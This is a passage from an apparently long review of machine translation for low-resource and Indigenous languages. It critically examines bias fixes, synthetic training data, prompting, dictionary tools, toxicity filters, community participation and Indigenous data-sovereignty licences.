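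Developers can correct a gender bias by adding training examples instead of deleting them. Zahraei and Emami fine-tuned mBART on 5,430 examples like those in their pronoun test. The fine-tuned model was 87.6% accurate on the test, against 35.4% for GPT-4. It also did well in Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in the training examples. But much of its lead over GPT-4 comes from the test requiring "one" for a person of unknown gender, which only the fine-tuned model had learned to write. When the context determined the pronoun, GPT-4 was still slightly more accurate.

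The fine-tuned model also became worse at ordinary translation. Its COMET score fell in all six languages, for example from −0.14 to −0.35 in Persian (higher is better). A safer intervention may achieve very little. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), a debiased version of an existing translation model was less than one percentage point more accurate on gender than the original in Spanish, French and Ukrainian.

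Further training can change other patterns in a model's output, as it did for the Basque model Latxa and for the Guarani Mbya model that was trained on scripture and then on everyday sentences.

### Training text made by another model

When a language has too few sentence pairs, a developer can have an existing model produce more, as Dhawan and colleagues did with NLLB and picture captions. These were the gains on human-made test sentences:

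| Language | Original pairs | Pairs added | chrF++ before | chrF++ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | 6,531 | 29,000 | 26.85 | 30.82 |
| Guarani | 26,032 | 27,051 | 42.00 | 44.00 |
| Quechua | 154,008 | 9,643 | 37.12 | 37.83 |

Gains were largest for the language with the least text. The paper describes translated captions only for Aymara and Guarani, so the added Quechua pairs may have come from elsewhere. No speaker of these languages read the output, and the researchers warn that machine-made pairs can introduce systematic biases.

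A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that human translators use a masculine form for 70% of doctors, while the model that makes the new pairs amplifies this to 100%. If half the pairs are machine-made, the new model learns from text in which 85% of doctors are men:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100% = 85%

With the Aymara mixture, where 82% of the pairs are machine-made, the share would be about 94%. The same thing would happen with a wrong word for a relative or a ceremony. Dhawan and colleagues removed pairs whose two sides differed greatly in length, but such a filter can't detect a wrong word that the older model uses every time.

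The gains may also be fragile. Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning*, reused the Guarani pairs as examples for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each Spanish caption, a search program found the 80 most similar Spanish sentences in the collection and added them to the prompt with their Guarani translations. On the development captions, chrF++ was 48 with the machine-made pairs and 21 without them, but on the final test it was only 23.

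Part of the drop is probably due to the prompt, which included 49 of the 50 development captions as further examples. But the team also used development captions for four other languages, whose scores fell by about five points at most. Only Guarani had machine-made examples, so most of the benefit from these examples apparently did not carry over to new captions. Running the final test without them would have settled the question, but the team did not do this.

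### Offering feminine, masculine and neutral versions

When a system can't determine whether a doctor is a man or a woman, it can show the user several translations. Google Translate began doing this for Turkish in 2018 by adding a feminine or masculine marker to the source sentence. The two translations sometimes differed in more than gender, so by 2020 Google had switched to producing one translation and rewriting it to change the gender.

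In *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023) tested their own rewriting method. Changing a feminine sentence to a masculine one is difficult because "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "I saw her car". Their method first has GPT-3.5 write a neutral version, "I saw them" or "I saw their car". Because the neutral words differ, a simple rule can then turn "them" into "him" and "their" into "his".

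The GATE X-E benchmark pairs Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian sentences with human translations in each gender. When the prompt included a few examples, the neutral versions were right 97% to 99% of the time and the gendered ones about 99%. However, this test used only 2,654 of the 5,828 sentences, mainly those in which pronouns alone showed gender. Nouns can also show gender. An English translation may use "sister" for both "kardeş", a Turkish word for a sibling of either sex, and "kız kardeş", which means a sister, so a program needs the Turkish to determine whether "brother" is also possible.

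The rewriter uses only the English text, which would cause errors in translations from Bengali. "Shikkhika" means a female teacher, but a sentence containing it may be translated as "She is a teacher", where only the pronoun shows gender. The rewriter would then offer "He is a teacher", contradicting the original. English readers also couldn't learn from a choice between "he", "she" and "they" whether the Bengali speaker used the respectful "tini" or the ordinary "shey".

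*FairQE* (2026) describes a design in which one language model first checks the source for words that reveal gender, and another changes the translation only where the source leaves gender open. The design is meant to make quality scores fairer, but a translator could use the same steps.

Users can also ask the system for alternative translations. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, found that such prompts produced more varied and more neutral translations from English into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch. Without these prompts, the systems mostly chose masculine forms, though less often in Dutch. *ConGA* (2026) reports the same masculine default in both models tested, so developers can't yet rely on newer models to avoid it. Neither study covers a low-resource target language, where it may be unclear which neutral wording speakers would accept.

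### Telling the model about the culture

Prompting is a popular remedy because it requires no training. The survey *CultureMINE* (2026) counts over 70 papers that propose prompting methods to improve how language systems handle culture.

The best test on actual cultural errors is the recipe study by Joshi and colleagues, in which adding context to the prompt restored the star fruit and the mortar but left in a chopping board that the cook never mentioned. The added context included background, sample translations, guidelines for preserving cultural details, and instructions about recipe structure. Mistral's scores rose from 1 to 4 or more in some cases. Because the team added everything at once, the samples might have caused most of the improvement and the cultural guidelines very little.

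Providing cultural information alone has been less effective. For Wixárika, an Indigenous language of Mexico, Dhawan and colleagues gave Gemini a glossary of common cultural objects with Spanish definitions. Neither of the two versions they tried raised the chrF++ score. That metric could miss a few better-chosen words, but the result is plausible because a Spanish definition doesn't show the model how to write a Wixárika sentence. The recipes required it to write English, which it does well.

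### Teaching a model to use a dictionary

Wayuunaiki is an Indigenous language of Colombia and Venezuela with about 420,000 speakers. In *Improving Low-Resource Translation with Dictionary-Guided Fine-Tuning and RL*, Mosquera, Robles and colleagues (2025) trained models to consult a Spanish–Wayuunaiki dictionary while translating into Wayuunaiki. They first trained their main model, a small 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 59,715 sentence pairs with inserted lookups of up to four randomly chosen words. The lookups seldom helped translate the sentence, but they taught the model how to request a dictionary entry and read the result.

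The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training makes the more successful ones likelier. For each Spanish sentence, the model wrote eight translations, looking up whichever words it chose. Each translation earned a reward, r, equal to its BLEU score against a human translation. In its simplest form, the method compares each reward with the average of the eight:

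advantage of translation i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) / 8

Training then raises the probability of translations with a positive advantage and of the lookups that led to them, so no one has to label which words need looking up.

BLEU rose from 3.08 after the first stage to 3.42 after the second. A 7-billion-parameter version reached 4.45. The dictionary itself improved the smaller model's scores by about 6%, or 0.2 points. The model looked up an average of 3.94 words per sentence when the limit was four, so it didn't become very selective.

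The dictionary explains some of this. Only 10.4% of the different Spanish words in the test had an entry, and only 16.3% of those entries gave the word used in the human translation, so the dictionary supplied the expected word for about 1.7% of the vocabulary. Some of the other entries may have given acceptable synonyms. Looser matching might help. *WARDEN* (2026), a system for Wardaman, an endangered Indigenous language of Australia, retrieves dictionary words with similar spellings and shows the model how closely each one matches.

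The Wayuunaiki study offers no evidence about cultural errors. Its test text was the opening of Jules Verne's *Journey to the Center of the Earth*, and the researchers had no access to a native speaker who could judge the output. BLEU is also a questionable reward for this purpose because it doesn't measure meaning, so training on it doesn't particularly discourage false religious terms.

### What a linguist found in four Uralic languages

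Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt*, provide better evidence because a linguist read every translation. They tested 68 literary sentences in each of four endangered languages of Russia: Komi-Zyrian, Moksha, Erzya and Udmurt. Software reduced every word to its dictionary form and looked it up. The results either went into the prompt of the model, Qwen3.8-27B, or were available for it to retrieve when needed.

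The linguist accepted an English translation if it kept the same people and events, however clumsy the wording, and otherwise recorded its main error:

| Result for 272 sentences | No dictionary | Entries in the prompt | Model asks for entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 13 | 43 | 55 |
| Whole situation replaced | 183 | 96 | 83 |
| Wrong word or idiom | 36 | 53 | 48 |
| Wrong person, gender or relative | 9 | 29 | 40 |
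| Other errors | 31 | 51 | 46 |

The word meanings in the dictionary entries improved the translations, rather than the grammatical information listed with them. The Udmurt dictionary gives no English equivalents, and adding its entries to the prompt left the number of accepted Udmurt translations at four.

Errors about people became more common with the dictionary, but it didn't necessarily cause them all. Without it, many sentences were too wrong for anyone to notice whether the people in them were right. The Moksha for "His chin trembled" came out as "The sun is setting" without the dictionary and "She is trembling" with it. In an Erzya sentence, the translation changed a father who began to laugh into an aunt. These translations are closer to the original, but a reader is also more likely to believe them.

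Even with the best method, the linguist rejected four out of five translations. The study relied on one judge, one model and one literary text. Of the 31 models the researchers tried, 14 never used the dictionary tools. Translation into the four languages failed under every condition. When the tools were available, 23% of the output was in the wrong language.

### Do several models translate culture better than one?

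*Preserving Cultural Identity with Context-Aware Translation Through Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Anik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides translation among four "agents", which are copies of the 8-billion-parameter language model Aya Expanse with different instructions. The first translates the English text, the second adapts idioms and cultural references, and the third polishes the result. The fourth uses web searches to check for errors and bias, and can send the text back for revision.

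The researchers claim that this system outperforms GPT-4o, based on their own reading of a few passages about festivals, religion and history in Hindi, Turkish and Hebrew. They report no scores or independent readers, and none of the three languages is endangered.

The printed translations don't support the claim well. The paper praises the system for including Kiddush, the Sabbath blessing over wine, and challah, the Sabbath bread. But the system's Hebrew translation replaces Kiddush with "kedushah", a different prayer, and challah with a general phrase for Sabbath bread. GPT-4o's translation uses the correct word for both. The system also calls Passover "Paskha", which in modern Hebrew normally means Easter. In its Hindi description of Diwali, the smoke of flowers fills the sky with joy, while GPT-4o's version has fireworks.

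A chain of agents that included a dedicated bias checker still gave a Jewish festival the name of a Christian one. The same small model did both the translating and the checking, so both steps may have had the same gap in knowledge. The researchers consider it a strength that their agents expand on traditions, but added explanations can misrepresent the original.

Chains may still be useful for cutting costs. Kim (2025), in *Multi-agentMT*, had a smaller, older model translate, correct and proofread, and reports quality comparable to that of larger systems at about half the cost in low-resource settings. That result concerns general quality and doesn't show whether the corrections removed cultural errors.

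### Blocking words in the output

A filter can also act after translation. *Seamless* (2023), a paper on Meta's speech translation models, describes one called MinTox, which checks the translation against a list of insults. If the translation contains an insult and the source sentence doesn't, the system translates again with the offending words forbidden. If both contain insults, MinTox leaves the translation alone, even when it is more insulting than the source.

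*ReSeTOX* (2023) describes a method that adjusts the model's internal weights during translation. Across 164 languages, it reduced the insults that the translation added by more than half on average, with almost no loss of quality. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023) reports that a later method, MinTox, removed twice as many of these insults from text translation as the earlier method, and up to 95% of them from speech translation.

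These filters can miss forms of a word that aren't on their lists, especially in languages where one word has many endings. Matching is also less reliable in languages written without spaces. Even when a filter blocks a wrong word, the model may not know the right one. A developer could forbid "Jesus" whenever the Guarani source doesn't name him, but a model that hasn't learned the word for tapir would probably produce another wrong word.

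Alastruey and colleagues have since built OmniTOX, a classifier for 1,600 languages that learns to recognise offensive text from examples. A version trained only on English and Spanish scored an average of 0.82 across 30 test languages, meaning it ranked an offensive sentence above a harmless one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could catch insults that no list contains. But English and Spanish examples are unlikely to teach it that using the ordinary Bengali pronoun can be a slight to someone who deserves the respectful one.

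## What do native speakers and cultural experts add to development?

Every translation system depends on people who know both languages, because someone had to write the sentences it learned from. Some projects ask speakers only to translate a list of sentences, while in others speakers choose what the system is for, settle the spelling, judge the output and can stop the work. Such projects have produced text and translation systems for languages that had almost none. It is far less certain that they also reduce cultural errors, because none of the projects below counted those errors with and without speakers' involvement.

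### From choosing a use to correcting errors

A project begins with deciding what people need to translate, and outsiders can easily guess wrong. Speakers of Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers, started their own translation project after members of a WhatsApp group wondered whether AI could speed up their work on the Bible. An engineer who knew how missionaries used the Bible might have assumed that no Indigenous community would want help translating it. In *Vavanagi*, Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) describe the platform they built, where 77 people have translated about 12,000 English sentences.

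A translation system's intended use determines which text is worth collecting. Singh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT*, trained models to translate Hindi into Bhili, an Indian language with at least 10 million speakers. When tested on school textbooks, a model trained on 10,000 textbook sentences scored 30.4 on chrF++, while one trained on 64,000 news sentences scored 20.5. A project that first asks teachers what they need may therefore require much less text. Speakers can also create text that no web search would find. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, mention a Namibian who held sessions where Damara speakers translated phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers.

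Native speakers notice what a source sentence leaves out when they translate it. A Javanese translator who reads "my sister is a teacher" will want to know whether the sister is older or younger. If the engineer hasn't thought to specify this, the translator has to guess.

Translators also need shared rules for spelling, names and borrowed words. Engineers can list what the rules should cover, but the rules themselves depend on how people speak and how they want their language to look. Igbo speakers who corrected translations for Nekoto and colleagues had to discuss whether to borrow foreign words for technical terms such as "data".

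During testing, a cultural expert can reject an accurate translation that nobody should say to an elder. On the Hula platform, a team of four reviewers checks translations for clarity, consistency and cultural appropriateness, much as the teachers in Hawaiʻi wanted to do with AI output. Deciding whether to release a system also requires this knowledge. Engineers can estimate that 5% of translations contain biblical wording, but community members can better predict who would take offence or be misled.

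Errors will still turn up after release, and a speaker who corrects one wrong kinship term can point out related terms that the model probably confuses too, while an engineer sees only one changed word. The Hula reviewers comment on faulty translations instead of rejecting them, and a translator or another reviewer then submits a better version.

### AdiBhashaa and four tribal languages of India

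*AdiBhashaa* (Singh and Kumar, 2025) describes 80,000 sentence pairs between Hindi and four tribal languages, with about 20,000 each for Bhili, Gondi, Mundari and Santali. Together, the four languages have about 22 million speakers. Singh and Kumar, who work at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, say they want speakers to be co-designers and not just annotators.

Researchers chose the Hindi sentences from school materials, government information, political speeches, news, health messages and everyday conversation. Teachers and language activists translated them, and could adapt idioms, examples and cultural references to their community. A separate group, often students or young researchers from the same communities, checked each sentence pair for accuracy, fluency and cultural sensitivity. They settled disagreements in discussions that also taught them how to analyse translation errors.

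The separate check is a strength, because people often overlook mistakes in their own writing. The training may also help more speakers lead such projects later. But Singh and Kumar don't report how many people took part, what they earned or how many sentences the checkers changed for cultural reasons. Speakers also seem to have had little influence over what the sentences were about, so "co-designers" is a generous description. They could decide how to express a government announcement in Mundari, but apparently not whether the collection should contain folk tales instead.

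The paper reports its results only in words. Models fine-tuned on the new text translated much better than the same models without it, and usually better than general language models that had seen a few examples. Translation into Hindi and English worked better than translation into the tribal languages. (Singh and Kumar say that none of the four languages was in the models they started from. This is wrong for Santali, which both NLLB and IndicTrans2 cover.)

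The team's larger Bhili collection, with 110,000 sentences, gives an idea of the size of the gains. These are chrF++ scores:

| Direction | NLLB, fine-tuned on the collection | GPT-4.5, shown ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi to Bhili | 42.3 | 31.2 |
| Bhili to Hindi | 60.6 | 49.7 |
| English to Bhili | 35.2 | 27.1 |
| Bhili to English | 53.0 | 45.2 |

Speakers' translations improved the system overall. GPT-4.5 is now old, but the gaps are large, and the NLLB model is small enough to run cheaply.

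A model can still lose a word that speakers deliberately supplied. Bhili speakers use the greeting "johar" at any time of day, and Singh and colleagues describe it as an expression of solidarity. One test sentence, from the Indian prime minister's radio programme, greets listeners with the Hindi "namaskar" and welcomes them to the 110th episode. The human translator kept "namaskar" but turned the welcome into "johar". The fine-tuned model just copied the Hindi word for "welcome". (Singh and colleagues present this as a failure to replace "namaskar", but their human translator didn't replace it either.)

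Some of the team's technical choices may have made such losses more likely. They discarded sentences of fewer than six words, such as "Thank you" and "Yes, sir", because these were often repetitive or uninformative, but greetings and polite phrases are often that short. They also used software to translate the Hindi into English, so the English version of this sentence would use "welcome", and a model could learn that "johar" means only that. AdiBhashaa probably contains more of these loose matches, because its translators had more freedom to adapt the text. That freedom makes the text read more naturally but gives a model less reliable evidence of what each word means.

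Native speakers read 100 of the Bhili model's translations and found Gujarati words, invented content and missing details. In a larger test, language experts marked errors in 1,000 passages. Their form had categories for accuracy, fluency, terminology and style, but none for culture, so the test did not measure how common cultural errors were.

### Masakhane

Masakhane gave participants more control over what to work on. According to *Masakhane* (2020), the project began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school, as open research that anyone could follow online. Members needed no qualifications and could change roles. Someone who wanted to translate teaching materials could use the project's tutorials to train a model on free computing services. Within a year, over 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined. Members built 46 translation models, mostly from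 English into African languages they had chosen themselves.

Most of the models learned from magazines of the Jehovah's Witnesses, so their scores on similar text said little about ordinary use. In only ten days, eleven volunteers corrected 707 translations in nine languages. Some of the translations were of a COVID-19 survey. For these, the volunteers' corrected versions served as the references for BLEU:

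| Language | Training pairs | BLEU on magazine text | BLEU on the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fon | 27,510 | 31 | 15 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 35 | 12 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 39 | 86 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 31 | 31 |

This method should produce high scores, because a volunteer who corrects a translation keeps whatever is usable. The low scores for Fon and Igbo therefore show that the magazine tests greatly overstated the models' quality. An outside engineer couldn't have discovered this from the magazine scores.

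The difference between Igbo and Yoruba is harder to interpret. Nekoto and colleagues attribute it to the many dialects of Igbo, which the model mixed, while the volunteer had to choose one. They may be right, but a strict Igbo reader and a lenient Yoruba reader would have produced a similar gap. The Yoruba model scored only 49 on translated talks, so its 86 on the survey is probably a poor guide to its general quality.

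Nekoto and colleagues treated the whole project as an experiment in participation and judged its success by the number and variety of people, languages and publications. They had no comparison group, and the volunteers did not count cultural errors. Masakhane's later work suggests that participation does not guarantee balanced text. Its members built MAFAND, the news collection in which Nigatu and colleagues found the lowest share of women's names. Even when African translators translate a news article perfectly, it is still about the same people.

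### The Brazilian development cycle

IBM Research built its first language model for Brazilian Indigenous languages without involving any Indigenous community. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Social Impact, Opportunities, and Ethical Constraints of Using AI*, admit that this arguably broke many ethical guidelines. They trained the model on Bible translations in 51 languages without asking permission or finding out whether anyone wanted the tools. They kept the model private, and explain that they wanted evidence that the technology could work before taking up people's time. This is a fair concern, but they could have asked people whether they wanted a translator before building the model.

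In 2023 the Tenondé Porã community, on the outskirts of São Paulo, invited Pinhanez and colleagues to work with students at its high school. The researchers held 14 workshops there over three months. Early on, they showed the students a Guarani Mbya translator they knew was poor, partly so the students would see them as people who could fail.

The students had almost no use for the translator. They spoke Guarani fluently but were still learning to write it, so the team turned to a dictionary and a tool that suggests word completions. The students seldom accepted the suggestions either, but they began to write longer sentences. One of the best workshops used pictures of a recent Guarani protest over land rights that ended in a confrontation with riot police. Many of the students knew people who had been there. Without the workshops, engineers might have spent months improving a translator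 that the students didn't need.

This experience led the team to propose a different development cycle. AI developers usually gather text from the web, train a model, release it, collect data from its users and retrain it. The Brazilian cycle starts with the community's approval and a rough model built from dictionaries, grammars and books. People try the model and help decide what to change, and the developers train it on what people write only if the community agrees. Over a longer period, community members learn to manage the data and take over the model.

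The main advantage is that people can react to a working tool before the developers have made all the important decisions. However, a rough model can produce something offensive, so Pinhanez and colleagues test prototypes only with the community's express permission. They acknowledge that they have yet to show that the cycle works. Work on Guarani Mbya stopped early because the community became worried about exposing its language and culture to the internet and asked the team to suspend the project.

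### Does participation reduce cultural errors?

The largest before-and-after improvement in these projects came from cleaning the data for Nheengatu, an Amazonian language that the Brazilian team worked on next. While rating translations by hand, the researchers noticed empty sentences and leftover dictionary notes in the data. They removed about 6% of the sentence pairs and fixed basic errors in about 10%. BLEU rose from 18.9 to 38.6, and the share of translations usable without correction rose from 18% to 48%.

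This is good evidence that someone should read the training text, but weak evidence for community participation, because the researchers appear to have done the cleaning themselves and the faults they removed had little to do with culture. They also cleaned the test sentences, which would have raised the scores even if the model had stayed the same.

AdiBhashaa's comparison also doesn't show whether giving translators a say in the project improves translation. It compares models with and without the new text, but translators with no say might have produced text that raised the scores just as much. Olewale and colleagues cite research from the Pacific which found that community-led documentation can produce larger and better collections than visiting linguists do. That research concerns data quality rather than translation errors, which can't yet be counted for Hula because it has no translation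 model.

Participation may also build trust, which matters even if the error rate stays the same. Some of the Guarani students took the team's interest in their language as a sign that outsiders valued their culture. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% of the Masakhane members who replied said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. Neither finding shows that the translations became less offensive.

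A fairly simple experiment could test whether review by elders reduces cultural errors. Two groups of translators would translate the same sentences, and elders would review only one group's work. Developers would train identical models on the two sets of translations, and speakers who didn't know which model was which would count the cultural errors in each model's output. If the review cut the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, the study would need about 900 translations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so reading 100 sentences, as the Bhili speakers did, would not be enough.

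Until someone runs such a test, the case for involving native speakers and cultural experts rests on reasoning and individual examples. The reasoning is strong for finding errors, since only someone who knows what a word means can notice its misuse. It is weaker for preventing errors, because the model may not use "johar" even after speakers add it to the training text.

### Pay and the shortage of speakers

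A team averaging ten professional translators, paid monthly in line with government rates, spent 27,000 hours on the Bhili collection, or about 15 minutes per sentence. By these figures, each translator would have worked more than 55 hours a week over the eleven-month project, so either the workload was very heavy or one of the numbers is wrong. To save time, the team translated 80,000 sentences by hand, then had a model draft the rest for native speakers to correct. This is faster, but a tired editor may accept a Hindi or Gujarati word that someone translating from scratch would not have chosen.

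Hula translators receive 0.10 kina per sentence, between two and three US cents. At the Bhili translators' pace, they would earn 0.40 kina an hour. They probably earn more because the Hula sentences are much shorter, but the payment is still small. Community members in cities, who tend to have more money but use Hula less, contribute 10 to 100 kina each to the fund. Translators may accept the low pay because the project belongs to their community. A company that paid them the same rate for text it intended to sell would be exploiting them.

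Masakhane's evaluators were volunteers, which favours people with free time and a good internet connection. In very small communities, even generous pay may not recruit enough people. Pinhanez and colleagues count 112 Brazilian languages with at most 100 speakers each, most of them elderly. Few of these communities could provide separate groups for translating and checking, which AdiBhashaa used. The Hula project plans to divide the work differently, with elders speaking their translations aloud and younger people writing them down.

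### Disagreement and prejudice among speakers

A project has to choose which dialect its system will learn. The Bhili collection covers the dialect spoken around Jhabua, a district of Madhya Pradesh, but people speak Bhili in four states. Native speakers compiled the word list that the team used to standardise more than 1,200 variant words and spellings. This gives the model more consistent text, but a Bhili speaker from Rajasthan may find the model's Bhili unfamiliar.

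Generations can also disagree about which words to use. The Hula reviewers noticed many words borrowed from Tok Pisin, the country's main common language, such as "ketolo" for a kettle and "lamepa" for a lamp. Teenagers in the village often speak Tok Pisin to one another. A translation system that avoids these words might sound old-fashioned to teenagers, while one that uses them might speed up a change that elders regret. Hula translators suggested letting people enter several translations of the same sentence, which would at least preserve both the older words and the borrowed ones.

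Average ratings can conceal these disagreements. In Nyalang and Debbarma's Kokborok study, an untrained native speaker rated the accuracy of translations at 3.64 out of 5 on average and a native researcher rated it at 3.84, yet the two hardly agreed on which translations were good. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* describes a plan to use many ordinary speakers instead of one or two with academic qualifications, which should make such differences easier to see.

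Speakers can also share the prejudices that a project is trying to remove. People who knew the language well presumably wrote the Afan Oromo school textbook in which most references were to males. A reviewer who thinks of doctors as men will see nothing wrong with a masculine verb, and one who looks down on another caste may not notice a missing respectful pronoun. None of these projects reports testing its reviewers for such biases. Tests with paired sentences would help, because their results don't depend on what the reviewers believe.

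Reviewers' authority within the community also matters. The four Hula reviewers are the administrators of the WhatsApp language group, so they answer to people who know them. Olewale and colleagues don't say how much influence women or teenagers have over the reviewers' decisions.

### Consultation that changes nothing

A developer can consult speakers without changing the project in response. To make this easier to spot, Olewale and colleagues ask who started, designed and runs a project, and who controls its data. They use the answers to place it on one of five levels, from consultation alone to full community control. They put their own project at the highest level, which seems fair because a Hula speaker started it and community members run it. AdiBhashaa would probably be at the second or third level, because researchers chose the sentences and designed the process.

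India's Ministry of Tribal Affairs has also launched Adi Vaani, a public translator for the same four languages. IIIT Hyderabad's *IIITH Plays Key Role In Adi Vaani* says a group of universities led by IIT Delhi developed it with Tribal Research Institutes in five states. The government Press Information Bureau's *22 Languages, Digitally Reimagined* (2025) says that working with these institutes and language experts ensures accuracy and cultural sensitivity, but it gives no example of a decision that speakers changed. The Guarani students worked on a much smaller project, but they persuaded the developers to turn from translation to other tools, and their community was able to stop the work.

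## Who should decide whether and how a language is machine translated?

The Guarani students' community could stop IBM's project because it had invited the researchers in. A company that collects text or recordings from the web needs no invitation, and speakers may hear of its model only after it is released. People disagree about whether such a company should get permission only from the copyright holder, or also from the people who wrote or recorded the material, or from the community as a whole.

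### What 22 speakers wanted

Mager and colleagues put the matter to 22 language activists, teachers and community leaders from twelve Indigenous peoples of the Americas, including the Aymara, Maya, Nahua and Zapotec. The researchers wrote to people through public accounts and project websites, approached people they already knew, and posted an open call on social media. Participants answered 12 questions anonymously, and two of them, a Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist, also gave interviews. (All but one answered in Spanish, and the researchers used machine translation to put the comments into English.)

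A strong majority of participants thought that machine translation would benefit their language. Fifteen approved of it for everyday talk, and 14 each for health, education, and culture and traditions. Some mentioned hospitals and government offices. Seventeen (77.3%) said their community did not restrict sharing the language with outsiders, and one wrote that nobody has the right to restrict its spread. But a community that is happy for outsiders to learn its language has not necessarily agreed to let a company train a model on its recordings. Most participants also wanted community members to take part in the research, though only one answer made official permission a condition.

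Respondents split almost evenly on using an experimental system that translates poorly. The paper reports 54.8% in favour and 45.5% against. These add up to more than 100%, so the first figure is probably a misprint for 54.5%, which would mean 12 people in favour and 10 against. The two answers on the form were that the public should not have such a system, and that it would be good to see the progress and help correct it. Someone who wanted volunteers to test the system before its release could have agreed with both.

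Of the answers about who should own the data, 29.4% favoured the community, 20.6% the speakers who made the translations, and 17% the research group. The remaining third or so presumably favoured public data without restrictions. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 22 participants, so participants could probably choose more than one answer. The options also mix ownership with access, since a community can own a collection and still publish it. One participant complained that academics and libraries held recordings of their people that the community could not access.

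Most participants named no topic when the researchers asked what should never be machine translated. Religion was the next most common answer. One person wrote "anything ceremonial", another named sacred songs such as a healer's, and some feared that a translator could reveal old ceremonial secrets. Others worried about the influence of Western religion. Mager and colleagues advise against using the Bible in large multilingual projects that have no close relationship with each community. A few participants were concerned about community assemblies, which can keep their decisions private because outsiders don't understand the language.

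The worries about secrets and assemblies, like the Armenian speakers' fear of online abuse, grow as translation improves. They mostly concern translation out of the language, while providing a hospital leaflet requires translation into the language. A community could accept a system that only translates into its language. This would give limited protection, because an outsider could use the system's output as parallel text to train a translator for the other direction. It also wouldn't be enough for a patient who wants to answer the doctor, which requires translation in both directions.

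Twenty-two people are too few to show what Indigenous peoples in general want. Even in a random sample of that size, a split of 12 to 10 would be consistent with support from about 35% to 73%. Everyone in this sample volunteered and used the internet, so it was not random, and people who already work on their language may be more enthusiastic about technology than their neighbours. There were also only about two participants from each Indigenous people. Mager and colleagues stress that the participants spoke for themselves and that the results apply only to the Americas.

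### OCAP, CARE and the Kaitiakitanga licence

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples control data about themselves, including recordings and texts in their languages. Its supporters want to fill a gap in the law. Copyright usually belongs to an author or publisher, and privacy law protects individuals. According to *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, by the First Nations Information Governance Centre, no Western law recognises a community's rights in its information. The United Nations declared in 2007 that Indigenous peoples have the right to control their oral traditions and literatures, but the declaration is not a binding treaty.

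OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. A committee in charge of a health survey of First Nations and Inuit in Canada drew up the principles in 1998. First Nations had long complained that outsiders studied them too much and did not return the results. Under OCAP:

- A community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information (ownership).
- It can decide on every stage of a project, from planning to the management of the data (control).
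- It can reach the data wherever someone else holds it (access).
- It physically holds the data, which lets it protect the other rights (possession).

A First Nation that applied OCAP to a translation system could decide whether the project should start, and could keep the sentence pairs on its own server. Each First Nation interprets the principles in its own way. The Centre describes them as specifically First Nations principles, so they do not necessarily suit Indigenous peoples elsewhere.

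The international CARE principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. As the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) explains, the Alliance published them in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles, which call for scientific data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A well-catalogued set of stolen recordings could meet all four FAIR requirements. CARE adds duties towards people, such as making sure that Indigenous peoples benefit from the data. ELOKA, an Arctic data organisation, lists CARE's more detailed principles, which include responsibility for Indigenous languages and worldviews.

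Neither set of principles gives anyone permission to use a particular file. A community needs an agreement or a licence for that. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand that now also develops language technology and belongs to five iwi (tribes), wrote its own licence, named after "kaitiakitanga" (guardianship). In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku Media explains that it considers itself the guardian of the recordings people have entrusted to it, not their owner. It judges requests for the data by Māori custom, and any benefit must go back to the source.

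One version of the licence, Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, covers Kaituhi, a tool that transcribes Māori speech. It forbids anyone to use Kaituhi to build Māori data sets or language models. People who upload recordings remain the guardians of them.

Creative Commons publishes standard open licences. Its Attribution licence lets anyone copy and adapt the material, even for profit, as long as they credit the source. The copyright holder gives permission once and cannot later withdraw it from people who follow the terms.

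| | Who decides about a new use | What the user owes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Commons Attribution | Nobody, as the copyright holder has already allowed it | Credit | Copyright licence |
| OCAP | The First Nation | Whatever the First Nation requires | Only through laws and agreements that adopt it |
| CARE | Indigenous peoples and their governing bodies | Benefit to the people concerned | Only through laws and agreements that adopt it |
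| Kaitiakitanga licence | The guardian of the data | A return of benefits to the source | Licence terms |

Te Hiku Media rejects simple open release of recordings because most Māori and other Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from it. Large companies have the computers and engineers to turn free recordings into products.

Running the licence takes a lot of work. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), Te Hiku Media says that its small team cannot respond to every request and prioritises Indigenous communities and those who support them. In *The Ethical Question* (2024), Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues call the licence a good strategy but doubt that ordinary open-source developers can contact a few people every time they want to use something. They also doubt that companies which have already ignored copyright will respect a new licence. Open licences have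 the same problem, since such companies could also ignore a requirement to give credit.

### The dispute over Meta's speech models

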